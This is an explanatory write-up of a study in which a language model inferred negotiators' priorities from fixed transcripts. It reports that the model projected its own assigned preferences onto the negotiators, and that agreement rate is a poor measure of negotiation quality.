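Language models from two families played 160 negotiations. Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a single language model 2,880 times to read one and report what a negotiator wanted. Each time, the model reading the transcript also had its own points table. In some versions, it took the role of one of the negotiators. In others, it was an outsider with a stake in similar deals, so the researchers could change its table without contradicting the transcript.

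| Version | Top priority named correctly |
|---|---|
| Reader is the other negotiator | 51.2% |
| Reader is an outsider | 53.8% |
| Outsider's table matches that of the negotiator it is judging | 66.6% |
| Outsider's table is opposed to it | 51.6% |
| Messages rewritten to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| Messages rewritten to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
| Negotiator described as senior | 52.8% |
| Negotiator described as junior | 52.8% |

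Guessing among the five issues would be right 20 per cent of the time, so the reader learned something from the transcripts. But changing the reader's own table while the transcript stayed the same changed its accuracy by 15 percentage points (95 per cent interval 10.9 to 19.1). A reader that relied on the transcript alone would have given the same answers in both versions. Li and colleagues conclude that the reader was projecting its own priorities onto the negotiator, which gave the right answer when the tables matched.

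People's own wants are often reasonable evidence about what others want, but that objection doesn't apply here because the researchers assigned the reader's table, which had no connection with the negotiation. A more serious limitation is that a single model was the reader throughout, and other models may project more or less. The reader also had a table in every version, so we don't know how accurate it would have been with no stake.

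Another result suggests that the reader relied heavily on what the negotiators had said. The reader took the part of one negotiator and had to say what the other believed that negotiator's top priority was. Its answers matched the other negotiator's reported belief 72.5 per cent of the time, although those beliefs were correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. The reader and the other negotiator could have formed the same impression from the conversation, whether or not it was accurate.

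The negotiations also show why the agreement rate is a poor measure. The agents reached agreement 96.2 per cent of the time, but only 0.7 per cent of their deals were on the Pareto frontier, and in 76.6 per cent they missed the best option on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. A random choice among the deals that both sides would accept would have done about as well on both measures. The agents did slightly better than random on total value, losing 20.5 per cent of what was available, compared with 24.1 per cent for the random choice.

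More accurate estimates were associated with only slightly better deals. In the half of the negotiations with the more accurate estimates, the agents lost 20.0 per cent of the available value, compared with 21.3 per cent in the other half. They found the best option on the shared issue 26.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent. Li and colleagues measured the estimates after the deals, so they can't say whether accuracy caused the difference.

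### Observers that use themselves as the template

Projection is a particular risk for observers that interpret others by asking what they would do themselves, and a test can easily miss it. If four pairs in five share a top priority, an observer that always answers with its own will score 80 per cent without looking at the other agent. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar preferences and pairs with opposed ones. They also suggest having an agent write down a hypothesis about its partner before it sees its own table, though they haven't tested this.

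SOM, the agent that Raileanu and colleagues built, uses its own strategy to model its partner but searches for the partner's goal. In their coin game, the two players always wanted different colours, so an agent that projected its own goal onto its partner would have been wrong every time, and SOM's success can't have come from doing that. A fuller test would vary the partners' goals and strategies separately, so that only some partners share the observer's goal, and only some plan as it does while others take unusual routes.

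Researchers could also repeat the audit's main test on such an agent by replaying the same partner's moves and changing only the observer's own goal. The result would be harder to interpret if the partner had been responding to the observer. A partner that has worked out that the observer wants orange may pick up orange coins to help, and the observer has to allow for this when it infers what the partner wants. It would therefore be best to use recordings of a partner that never knew the observer's goal, because any change in the estimate of the partner's goal would then have to come from the observer.
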